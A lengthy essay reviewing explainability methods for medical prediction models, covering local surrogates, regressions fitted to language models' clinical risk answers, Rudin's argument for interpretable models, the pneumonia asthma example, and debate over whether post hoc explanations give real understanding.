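LIME's default width is 0.75 × √n, where n is the number of variables, so for nine variables it is 2.25. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that a width above 1 can't be regarded as truly local. This criticism is slightly unfair, because distances between patients also grow with the number of variables. With nine standardised and uncorrelated variables, two random patients are typically about 4.2 apart. But when only one variable changes, a width of 2.25 standard deviations covers most of the population, so it would probably include the whole lactate curve.

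### Local surrogates that can bend

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list more than a dozen variants of LIME. Some replace the line with a rule. Anchors searches for conditions that almost always lead to the same prediction, while LORE fits a small decision tree near the patient and also reports which changes would reverse the prediction. A rule suits the lactate example better than a slope because "lactate is 4 or more" describes the patient's situation directly.

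Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, joins several straight lines together. Each piece is a hinge, a term that stays at zero until the variable passes a certain value and then rises or falls steadily. Two hinges reproduce the lactate curve exactly:

Log-odds = −3 + max(0, lactate − 2) − max(0, lactate − 4)

A doctor could read this formula or look at a plot of it, but HF-LIME combines the terms for each variable into a single contribution. If it adds the coefficients, the +1 and −1 in this example cancel out, and the explanation loses the shape the hinges captured.

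HF-LIME also samples differently from LIME. As Shrestha and colleagues describe it, LIME draws artificial patients from everywhere and gives distant ones little weight, which can leave few useful cases near the patient whose prediction is being explained. HF-LIME draws them from that patient's neighbourhood, a technique it takes from an earlier method, LEMON, which still fits a straight line.

Shrestha and colleagues compared the three methods on five datasets, including ones on diabetes, breast cancer and liver disease. They measured the typical gap between the surrogate's predicted probability and the complex model's. For a neural network trained on the diabetes data, with the default width, the gap was 0.242 for LIME, 0.145 for LEMON and 0.139 for HF-LIME. Nearly all the improvement here came from better sampling. With a width of 0.1, LEMON's gap was 0.015 and HF-LIME's was 0.001, so the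 hinges helped much more. Across all the tests, LEMON's average gap was 47% smaller than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% smaller.

The comparison with LIME probably makes both newer methods look better than they are. For a network trained on the breast cancer data, LIME's gap at the default width was 0.985. A surrogate that always gave a probability of 50% could never be off by more than 0.5, so LIME, as it was run here, did far worse than a constant guess. The comparison between HF-LIME and LEMON is more useful, and HF-LIME's average gap was 32% smaller.

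Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate. Their program fits an ordinary tree near the patient, converts it into a small network with gradual splits, and adjusts those splits to match the complex model more closely. They measure fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the complex model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. For a deep network, the results on the two medical datasets were as follows:

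| Local surrogate | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary tree | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Neural decision tree | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The linear model missed almost half the variation on the breast cancer data but did well on diabetes, so a hospital can't assume that LIME will be as faithful on one problem as it was on another. Extra flexibility doesn't always help. On house prices, one of the non-medical datasets, the linear model reached 0.87 and the neural decision tree 0.71.

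Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that people can still follow a path through their tree to a rule. This is doubtful, because every leaf contributes to the prediction, as in a soft tree. Their explanations also varied more between runs than LIME's on most datasets. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest this variation may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That might help a researcher who compares many runs, but a doctor normally sees only one.

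### Survival times and medical histories

Many medical models predict when an event will happen as well as whether it will. For these, Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, replaced LIME's linear model with a Cox model. It describes a patient's cumulative hazard H, the risk that has built up by time t, as

H(t) = H₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)

where H₀ is a baseline shared by all patients. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so the program can easily find the coefficients that best match the complex model's predictions for the artificial patients. As *SurvLIMEpy* (2023), a software package for the method, describes it, these coefficients are the explanation.

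A Cox model assumes that each variable multiplies the hazard by the same amount at all times. *SurvBeX* (2023) points out that this assumption can fail even in a small neighbourhood. Suppose a complex model predicts that an operation doubles a patient's rate of death in the first month and halves it afterwards. SurvLIME has to give the operation a single coefficient, which might be close to zero. SurvBeX replaces the Cox model with an estimator that doesn't make this assumption.

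The review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) also criticises how SurvLIME's inventors tested it. They concentrated on whether it found the right coefficients, and did not compare its explanations with those of other local methods. Finding the right coefficients only shows that SurvLIME found the best Cox model, which may still describe the complex model badly.

Randomly changing a list of diagnoses can produce a medical history that no patient would have. Doctor XAI (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) addresses this with a medical ontology, a hierarchy that groups related diagnoses. It explains Doctor AI, a network that uses a patient's earlier visits to predict what will happen at the next one. Doctor XAI uses the ontology to find and generate similar histories, fits a decision tree to the network's predictions for them, and extracts a rule from the tree.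 The approach depends on how the ontology defines similarity, which may differ from how the network represents it.

### Regressions on the answers of language models

Surrogates are an obvious way to explain language models, which have far too many parameters to inspect and whose makers often let users only submit questions and read the answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, studied GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in versions from 2023 and 2024 that newer models have since replaced. They described 20,000 simulated patients to each model, giving 20 risk factors for each patient, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and asked for the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. They collected ten answers per patient from each model, 600,000 in all, and fitted a linear regression to each model's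 answers.

The coefficients show how the models' answers changed with each risk factor. Diabetes added 14.6 percentage points to the risk in GPT-4's regression, 8.3 in Claude's and 4.9 in Gemini's. Han and colleagues also highlight the waist-to-hip ratio. Its coefficient was nine times larger for Claude than for GPT-4, and slightly negative for Gemini, although a high ratio is an established risk factor. The differences in this coefficient hardly matter in practice, because even a large increase of 0.1 in the ratio changed the predicted risk by less than half a percentage point in all three regressions.

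The second experiment concerned the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors estimate it from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, but medical societies have since rejected this adjustment, and a 2021 version dropped it. Han and colleagues gave the models another 20,000 simulated patients, described as White or Black, and fitted an equation of the same form to the answers. The last column of this table applies each multiplier to a Black patient whose estimate would be 50 if the patient were White:

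| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Estimate instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 50 |

Doctors usually treat a persistent value below 60 as chronic kidney disease, so Claude's adjustment could hide the disease in this patient. In another experiment, on lung function, all three models gave lower estimates for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have also rejected.

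The kidney result is convincing even if the equation describes the models imperfectly, because Han and colleagues assigned race at random. The Black and White simulated patients were therefore alike on average in age, sex and creatinine, and comparing the two groups' average answers (on a logarithmic scale) would give almost the same multiplier as the equation. But the multiplier is an average, and a model might apply the old adjustment in some answers and leave it out of others.

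Han and colleagues report how well the regressions fit the models' answers, but only in the supplement. R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 for cardiovascular risk and from 0.84 to 0.96 for kidney function. They calculated R² on the same answers they used to fit the regressions, which matters little with so many answers and so few coefficients. A more important limitation is that all the patients were simulated.

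The simulation drew each risk factor independently, so a simulated patient could easily have very high blood sugar but no diabetes. It also gave diabetes to half the patients, chronic kidney disease to half and an irregular heartbeat to half. Among the real people in the study's later test, only 4.5% had diabetes and about 1% had each of the other two conditions. The regressions may therefore fit the answers well for very sick simulated patients but badly for ordinary people.

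One published example suggests that these regressions can misstate a model's answer for an individual patient. Han and colleagues print the description of a 64-year-old woman with abnormal blood fats and a family history of heart disease, but none of the other listed conditions. The model answered 9.5% all three times, though they don't say which model it was. Their regression coefficients give her a risk of about 20% for GPT-4, 16% for Claude and 12% for Gemini. For a healthy 45-year-old woman with normal measurements, the GPT-4 regression gives a risk of about −7%, which is impossible.

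The test on real people used UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of 357,113 participants, 6.4% had a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery within ten years. The regressions ranked participants by risk slightly better than two established risk scores, with C statistics of 0.732 to 0.740 compared with 0.727 and 0.720. The regressions' extra risk factors seem to explain this small advantage. When Han and colleagues limited GPT-4's regression to the risk factors in the better of the two scores, leaving out race, its C statistic fell to 0.724. In a similar test for stroke, with 370,149 participants, the regressions did as well as an established score.

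Han and colleagues present the UK Biobank result as evidence that the regressions are worth interpreting, since poor predictions would mean "a failed approximation". This confuses accuracy with fidelity to the language models. A perfect imitation of a bad model would predict badly, and a regression with sensible coefficients can rank patients well while misdescribing the language model. The researchers compared the regressions' predictions only with what happened to the participants. To test fidelity on real people, they would have had to give the language models the participants' details and compare the answers with the regressions' predictions.

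That test would suit a different use, which Han and colleagues also propose. They have put a regression online as a risk calculator, and point out that it always gives the same answer for the same patient and is about 900 to 2,100 times faster than the language models. A doctor who used the calculator would be relying on a student model. GPT-4's regression would need recalibrating before being used this way, because its average predicted risk in UK Biobank was 13.7%, more than twice the actual rate.

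## The case for an interpretable model from the start, and what it costs in accuracy

A surrogate is worth building only if the hospital needs to keep the complex model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that keeping it is rarely necessary. She had worked on risk models for healthcare, criminal justice, electricity grids and lending, and had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. She recommends building a model that people can read, such as a point score, a rule list or an additive model, and using it to make the predictions.

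### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues against explaining a black box with a simple surrogate model. If the surrogate always agreed with the black box, the hospital could use the surrogate alone. If the two sometimes disagree, the surrogate misdescribes the black box for some patients, and a doctor doesn't know which. With 90% agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong, and Rudin concludes that the doctor can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

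The first half of the dilemma also supports distillation, because a hospital could install a perfectly faithful surrogate as a student. The second half is convincing for a doctor who reads one explanation about one patient, but weaker for an auditor looking for faults. Bastani and colleagues' tree imitated their forest imperfectly, but it still led them to the odd pattern with nail infections, which they could then check in the data.

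Even close agreement between a surrogate's predictions and the complex model's doesn't mean that the two use the same variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and said that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that doesn't use it. Similarly, a medical surrogate might attribute a prediction to a drug when the complex model based it on the disease that the drug treats.

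Complex models also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If staff get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. For a score with five variables, the figure is about 5%.

Rudin says readable models often predict well when the data are structured and the variables are meaningful, as with age, blood pressure and diagnoses. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons on fixed datasets, although a team with a black box can also find errors in its data, for example with a surrogate.

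Rudin considers two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that black boxes would rarely if ever be used if developers had to prove that no such model exists. That proof is close to impossible, because a failed search shows only that the developers didn't find one. The weaker rule would make developers report how well interpretable methods performed on the same task. Many medical studies would fail this weaker rule, including Lan and colleagues' study of atrial fibrillation.

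### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often predict about equally well from the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that where many models fit about equally well, there is often a simpler one that performs similarly on new data.

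*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) sets out the main step as a geometric argument. It treats each model as a point, with the distance between two points showing how much the models differ, and calls a model good if its performance is within some margin of the best. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If every model within δ of a complex model is good, the simple one must be good too. If the set of good models contains four such neighbourhoods of radius δ, centred on complex models at least 2δ apart, it contains at least four simple models.

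The argument's weakness is its assumption about δ. Suppose a network's performance stays acceptable as long as no patient's predicted risk changes by more than two percentage points. A point score that matches the network that closely is then acceptable too. But if the closest score differs by five percentage points for some patients, the argument doesn't show that an acceptable score exists.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains when the set of good models is large. Many medical outcomes are noisy, meaning that they can differ between patients with identical records. Noise makes complex models do worse on new patients, so developers have to choose from a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. Recognising a chair in a photograph doesn't involve this noise, because the same photograph always shows a chair.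 Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate image and language tasks, but says they have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

This goes too far, because noise doesn't guarantee that a simple model can come close to a complex one. Predicting from a chest X-ray whether a patient will be alive in five years is a noisy problem, but a short formula using individual pixels is unlikely to do it well. The amount of noise also depends on the model's inputs. Two patients with the same average heart rate may have different heart tracings, and a network that uses the tracings may be able to identify which patient is in danger. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when the outcome is noisy and the inputs are a limited set of meaningful variables.

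Breiman thought that simple models usually sacrifice accuracy. Rudin replies that he was comparing complex models with linear ones and with trees from his own 1984 program, which chooses splits by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. She would include additive models and optimised trees, which are more flexible but can still fit on a sheet of paper. When Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores, told Breiman at the time that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, Breiman called it an exception.

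### The pneumonia model and the asthma error

The best-known medical example of an additive model comes from Rich Caruana, who had earlier helped develop model compression. In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, returned to a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with a C statistic of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

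The reason was that another program had learned a rule from the same project's data that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying of pneumonia. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

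The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they were more worried about patterns they didn't know about. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed.

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as the networks but as easy to check as the rules. They used an additive model with pairwise terms:

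Log-odds of death = b₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve for one variable, and each f_ij is a surface for two variables together. In logistic regression, every f_j is a straight line and there are no surfaces unless the developer adds them. Here the program used boosting to build the curves from many shallow trees. It repeated this on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew error bars on each curve from the variation between the results.

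After fitting the single-variable curves, the program searched for pairs of variables that could explain the remaining errors. The 46 variables form 1,035 possible pairs, and the model kept ten, a number chosen by cross-validation. One pair was age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but was highest for the youngest among those with cancer. The finished model had 56 terms, and a doctor could view each one as a graph or a heat map.

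The asthma error was easy to see in the graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s study had missed both. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data had no values in that range. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered them as zero.

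Doctors can correct a term by deleting it or redrawing its graph. Suppose the asthma term subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds, and a patient's other findings give a 10% risk of death. If the patient also has asthma, the model predicts 6.3%. Deleting the term brings the prediction back to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 gives 15.5%. Caruana and colleagues centre each term on zero so that removing one doesn't shift the predictions overall.

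The data include few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment, so they can't show which correction is right, and doctors have to choose the new value from their own knowledge. The usual accuracy test can't confirm their choice either. Patients with asthma died less often in the hospital's old records, so a corrected model will probably score slightly worse on those records than the dangerous uncorrected one.

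The asthma story is therefore strong evidence for reading a model before using it, but a good surrogate might have exposed the same error, as Bastani and colleagues' tree did with a similar one. The additive model has the advantage that its graph is the model, so a doctor who changes the graph changes the predictions. Developers would have to retrain a black box and check whether the pattern had returned through a related variable, such as wheezing.

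Caruana and colleagues tested the method on pneumonia and on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The C statistics were as follows:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive, single variables only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
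| Additive with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, of whom perhaps 470 died, so most of the differences in that column could be due to chance. The readmission test is more informative because it had 100,823 patients. Logistic regression was clearly worse there, while the additive model with pairwise terms matched the boosted trees. This supports Rudin's point that linear models are a poor test of what simple models can do.

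The readmission model, however, started from 3,956 variables and had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each added to one patient's risk, and they estimate that often fewer than 100 matter for a given patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from having had 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year. These contributions are exact, unlike a LIME explanation, but nobody has checked all 4,456 terms for another error like the one with asthma.

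### How large the gap is on hospital records

A 2019 systematic review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues found no average advantage for machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction after excluding comparisons at high risk of bias. Much larger datasets and newer methods have become available since then.

Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, used British general practice records to predict which people aged 65 or over would have an emergency hospital admission within a year. About 20% did. The researchers compared a logistic regression with the lasso penalty, a random forest, and a deep network that also used the order and timing of events in each patient's history. They trained the models on 570,125 patients and tested them on another 63,347.

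| Model | C statistic in cross-validation | C statistic on test patients | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression | 0.705 | 0.733 | 0.817 |
| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.710 | 0.759 |
| Deep network | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.391 |

Aslam and colleagues conclude that the lasso is the best model to deploy, but it ranked last in cross-validation and first on the test patients. Chance can't explain the change, because with roughly 12,700 admissions in the test group it would rarely move a C statistic by more than about 0.005, and the lasso's rose by 0.028. The researchers gave admitted patients extra weight when they fitted the lasso and the forest for the final test, but this usually has little effect on how a model ranks patients. Until someone explains the reversal, neither ranking is reliable. Both sets of results suggest, however, that the deep network had no large advantage, even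 with more than half a million training patients.

The calibration results are also less clear than they look. The ideal slope is 1. At the network's slope of 0.391, a difference of 1 between two patients' predicted log-odds corresponds to a real difference of only about 0.39, so its predictions are too extreme. However, Aslam and colleagues measured the slopes after a recalibration step that should have brought them close to 1, so their low values are surprising. The average gap between predicted and observed risks instead favours the network, at 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the forest and 1.3 for the lasso.

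The network may have gained little because, as Aslam and colleagues suggest, an older person's risk of admission depends mostly on which conditions and medicines they have, and much less on the order in which these appeared. Even a readable type of model can become too large to follow. Their lasso kept 548 coefficients, which they consider "tractable", but no doctor could keep track of that many.

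Simple models compare less well on intensive care data. In Karim and colleagues' Boston data, XGBoost ranked patients clearly better than logistic regression did. Part of this gap probably arose because the regression fitted straight lines to most of the variables, so an additive model with curves would have been a fairer competitor. Xie and colleagues' nine-variable score, whose bins allow for such curves, came closer to the random forest with all 24 variables.

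Tabular foundation models are a newer challenge to Rudin's position. Developers train these large networks on many other tables before a hospital uses them. Some, such as TabPFN, then take the hospital's past records and a new patient's data as input and predict the outcome without further training. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* in which the second version of TabPFN outperformed all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The third version can handle a million rows.

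Many clinical datasets have fewer than 10,000 patients, so if this result carries over to them, Rudin's claim that neural networks offer little improvement on noisy tabular data will be wrong. But beating every earlier method across a benchmark doesn't show how much better a network would predict deaths or admissions than a well-fitted additive model. A fair test would compare both on the same patients, for calibration as well as ranking. A hospital would also give up more readability with TabPFN than with boosted trees, because TabPFN doesn't fit a separate formula to the hospital's data and so has no trees to inspect.

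### Additive models for clinical notes

Free text has no columns, so developers can't draw a curve for each variable. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) applies the additive idea to whole passages. Its method, CALM, divides a note into parts such as the chief complaint, the medical history and the physical examination. A language model scores each part separately, and the average of the scores, plus a constant, determines the predicted risk. A doctor can see exactly how much the medical history, for example, raised the predicted risk, because no other part of the note affected its score.

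K and colleagues compared CALM with the usual approach, in which the same language model reads the whole note at once. They trained both on 7,027 admission notes from intensive care and tested them on 9,773, including 1,020 from patients who died. With the best language model, the C statistic was 0.862 for CALM and 0.874 for the usual approach. Across seven language models, CALM's C statistic was 0.006 to 0.016 lower. In a test that used long discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, CALM scored lower with two language models and slightly higher with two others. That test included only 261 deaths, so the differences may be due to chance.

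This approach loses little accuracy, but it makes the model only slightly more readable. A doctor learns that the medical history raised the risk, but not which sentence did so or why, because the language model that scored it is still a black box. Dividing the notes into smaller pieces makes the contributions easier to check. When K and colleagues converted each note into 50 questions and answers, a doctor could see the score for each answer. The C statistic with the same language model fell to 0.842. Much of that loss came from the conversion, since the C statistic for the ordinary approach also fell, to 0.857.

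Scoring the parts separately also means the model can't account for pairs that matter only in combination, such as a normal-looking test result in a very old patient. An extended version of CALM adds terms for pairs of parts, like the surfaces in the pneumonia model. Another version uses distillation, with the ordinary language model as the teacher and CALM as the student. K and colleagues report that both reduce the gap.

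Neither approach gives usable risk estimates without correction. K and colleagues trained on equal numbers of patients who died and survived, but only about 10% of the test patients died. An uncorrected prediction of 50% would therefore correspond to a real risk of roughly 10%.

### Images and genomes

Images are the hardest case for Rudin's argument, and she accepts that reducing an image to a few pixels makes no sense. She proposes a network with a prototype layer instead. During training, the network picks out parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular species of bird. It then compares a new image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to classify it. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on.

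The model's comparisons with earlier cases are part of its calculation, not a post hoc explanation. But a deep network still computes the similarity. A radiologist can see that the model matched a shadow to an earlier tumour, but not whether the match was based on shape, brightness or a scanner artefact. The comparisons are more informative than a heatmap, but they don't make the model interpretable in the way that a point score is.

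In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls interpretability strong when the whole model has a simple structure, as with a small tree, and moderate when developers combine deep learning with readable components. He doubts that strong interpretability is feasible in much of medicine, and notes that nearly all the recent breakthroughs there have come from deep learning. But he defends the moderate kind, using the example of a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

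Grote's doubt is well founded for scans but less so for tables. He mentions models that predict kidney failure from health records, where so many variables matter that a person would struggle to estimate the risk. But having many variables doesn't by itself require a deep network, as the additive readmission model shows. His other worries apply to simple models too. Medical knowledge is incomplete, so a doctor who sees an unexpected curve may not know whether it is an error or a discovery. Grote also cites research in which people struggled to spot mistakes even in quite simple models, because there was too much information to take in.

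*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., *Science*, 2021) also treats image recognition and genetic prediction as tasks that may need black boxes. No short formula can recognise a tumour from individual pixels, but many genetic risk scores just add a weight for each of thousands of DNA variants. Such a score is simple, though too long to read in full, and a doctor can look up any weight in it. Genetic prediction needs a more complex model only if variants affect each other in ways that a sum can't capture. Developers can test this by comparing the two kinds of model on new patients.

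### When the more accurate model is a black box

For some tasks, a hospital may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The philosopher Alex John London argues that it should choose accuracy unless there is concrete assurance that a simpler model benefits patients in some way that makes up for its errors. Without that assurance, he says, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

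Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its predictions. A less accurate model could therefore do more good if doctors acted on its predictions more often. As an invented example, suppose a black box correctly flags 75 of 100 patients who need treatment, and doctors act on 60% of those alarms, so they treat 45 patients. If an interpretable model correctly flags only 70 but doctors act on 80% of those alarms, they treat 56.

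Whether it would do so depends on how doctors behave. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. Experts are especially prone to this, as are people who find the program opaque. But greater trust in a readable model is useful only if doctors can still recognise its mistakes. If they also act on more of its false alarms, some patients will receive treatment they don't need.

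## Whether an approximation counts as an explanation

If a black box predicts clearly better than any interpretable model, a hospital may want to keep it and add a post hoc explanation. Lawmakers have been moving towards requiring such explanations, but Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in 2021 that this would be a mistake in healthcare. They mainly criticise surrogate models, which they doubt give doctors any real understanding. They don't object to interpretable models.

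### From an imperfect copy to "ersatz understanding"

Their argument has five steps:

1. The black box makes the predictions, usually because it is the most accurate model available.
2. The surrogate only approximates the black box.
3. The reasons that the surrogate gives are therefore not necessarily the reasons for the prediction.
4. A doctor who reads them is unlikely to learn how the black box works, but may well come away feeling that they understand it. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".
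5. After a mistake, the surrogate is a poor basis for working out what went wrong and who was responsible.

Suppose an alarm goes off for a patient in intensive care, and the surrogate gives high lactate as the main reason. The doctor treats the likely cause of the high lactate and the level falls, but the alarm continues because the black box was responding to the patient's breathing rate. Without an explanation, the doctor might have checked for other problems from the start.

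Developers can check an interpretable model before any patient depends on it, because it uses the same formula for every patient. Nobody can do this with a local surrogate, because a new one is fitted for each patient.

Accountability is harder still when a product combines several models. One network might analyze the scan, another extract facts from the notes, and a third combine the results. An investigator would then need an explanation of each. If each explanation is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only 73% of the time. But an investigator who has the patient's saved data can rerun the black box, changing one input at a time, instead of relying on surrogates.

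The fourth step is the weakest. That the stated reasons are not necessarily the real ones doesn't mean they are usually wrong, or that a doctor learns nothing from them. The argument applies equally to a surrogate that is right about 19 patients in 20 and one that is right about half, though the two are very different.

Babic and colleagues also warn that a legal requirement could keep accurate models off the market if those models are hard to approximate. They accept that the requirement would do little harm where simple models predict about as well as complex ones.

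### Testing the black box instead

Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how well a system performs when its intended users work with it. This would require well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. When they wrote, manufacturers had brought most medical AI devices to the American market by showing that each was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a trial.

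Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam take a similar view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). In a passage quoted by Mayo (2022) in *The AI/ML Wars*, they point out that scientists have competing explanations of how acetaminophen (paracetamol) works, but randomised trials have shown it to be safe and effective. They want developers to validate AI systems in as many different populations as possible. In a passage quoted by Holm (2023) in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, they say this includes showing that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups don't fare disproportionately badly. They add that explanations have no performance guarantees and that researchers rarely test them.

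Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, call this a false dichotomy, because a hospital can have both a thorough evaluation and an explanation. They also dispute the comparison with drugs. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example, because its users need to recognise when something is going wrong. An AI model can rely on a chance correlation or become unreliable when the data change, and it can spread quickly to many hospitals. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat.

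The asthma error in the pneumonia data shows why a trial may not be enough. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 2,000 patients with pneumonia to care with or without a model that has learned this error, and 100 patients in each group have asthma. If the model raises the death rate among patients with asthma from 5% to 10%, about five more will die, and the analysts could easily attribute the difference to chance. A developer who had found the pattern beforehand could have prevented those deaths.

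Cinà and colleagues give little evidence that post hoc explanations do this. In 2022 they wrote that developers discard "the vast majority of models" before testing because explanations show them to be clinically implausible, but they cited no study. In the 2025 version they say only that developers may discard models this way, and they call explainable AI "a useful tool" against loss of control instead of "our main tool". Both versions cite Letham's stroke model as a success, but that model is interpretable, so it supports Rudin's case and is not evidence about surrogates.

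Babic and colleagues also propose letting users change the inputs and see how the prediction responds. Their example is a decision aid for parents whose baby may be born at the edge of viability. The parents and a neonatologist can use it together to see how the uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. They say there is growing evidence that people who can interact with an algorithm are more willing to accept its predictions.

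This is closer to a post hoc explanation than they suggest. LIME starts the same way, but then fits a line to the black box's predictions. In the earlier lactate example, the patient's level was 4.5 mmol/L and the predicted risk of death was 27%. A doctor who tried 4.2, 3 and 2 would get risks of 27%, 12% and 5%. These are the black box's own predictions, and they show the flat part of the curve that a straight line hides. But a doctor can try only a few combinations. Ten variables with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and any of them could produce a surprising prediction.

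### Whether an explanation has to be exact

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that surrogates don't reproduce the black box's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. Hatherley also co-wrote the 2023 defence of interpretable models. The two positions are compatible because the 2023 paper is about which model to choose, while the 2025 paper is about what to do once a hospital has a black box.

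Their argument draws on the philosophy of science, where many hold that a model can be false in places and still help people understand something. Medicine relies on such models, such as the rule that average blood pressure roughly equals the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels. The formula treats blood flow as steady, although the heart pumps in beats. It still explains why a drug that widens the vessels lowers the pressure. It can't explain why stiff arteries increase the gap between the upper and lower readings, but doctors know this and use a different model for that.

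So imperfect fidelity alone doesn't defeat an explanation. The harder problem is telling a useful simplification from a misleading one. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The gas law ignores the forces between particles, which hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. The Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplified the calculations but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. On the account of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a simplification should distort only what makes no difference to the result.

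Sullivan turns this into tests for explanations of AI models. One is to remove the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box's decision changes. Suppose the earlier patient, with a lactate of 4.5, is on a ward that raises an alarm at a 10% risk. With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME gave lactate a weight of zero. That explanation fails the test if the lactate value is replaced with 2, which lowers the risk to 5% and stops the alarm, but passes if it is replaced with 4.2, which changes nothing. A fair test therefore has to specify the replacement values, and the explanation should state the range of values it covers, such as "lactate makes no difference between 4.2 and 4.8".

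Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, as they stand, don't reliably meet this standard. Physicists also know where the gas law breaks down, whereas a doctor looking at a LIME bar chart usually doesn't know where the approximation stops working. This objection is better than Babic and colleagues' because it allows for a surrogate whose limits are stated.

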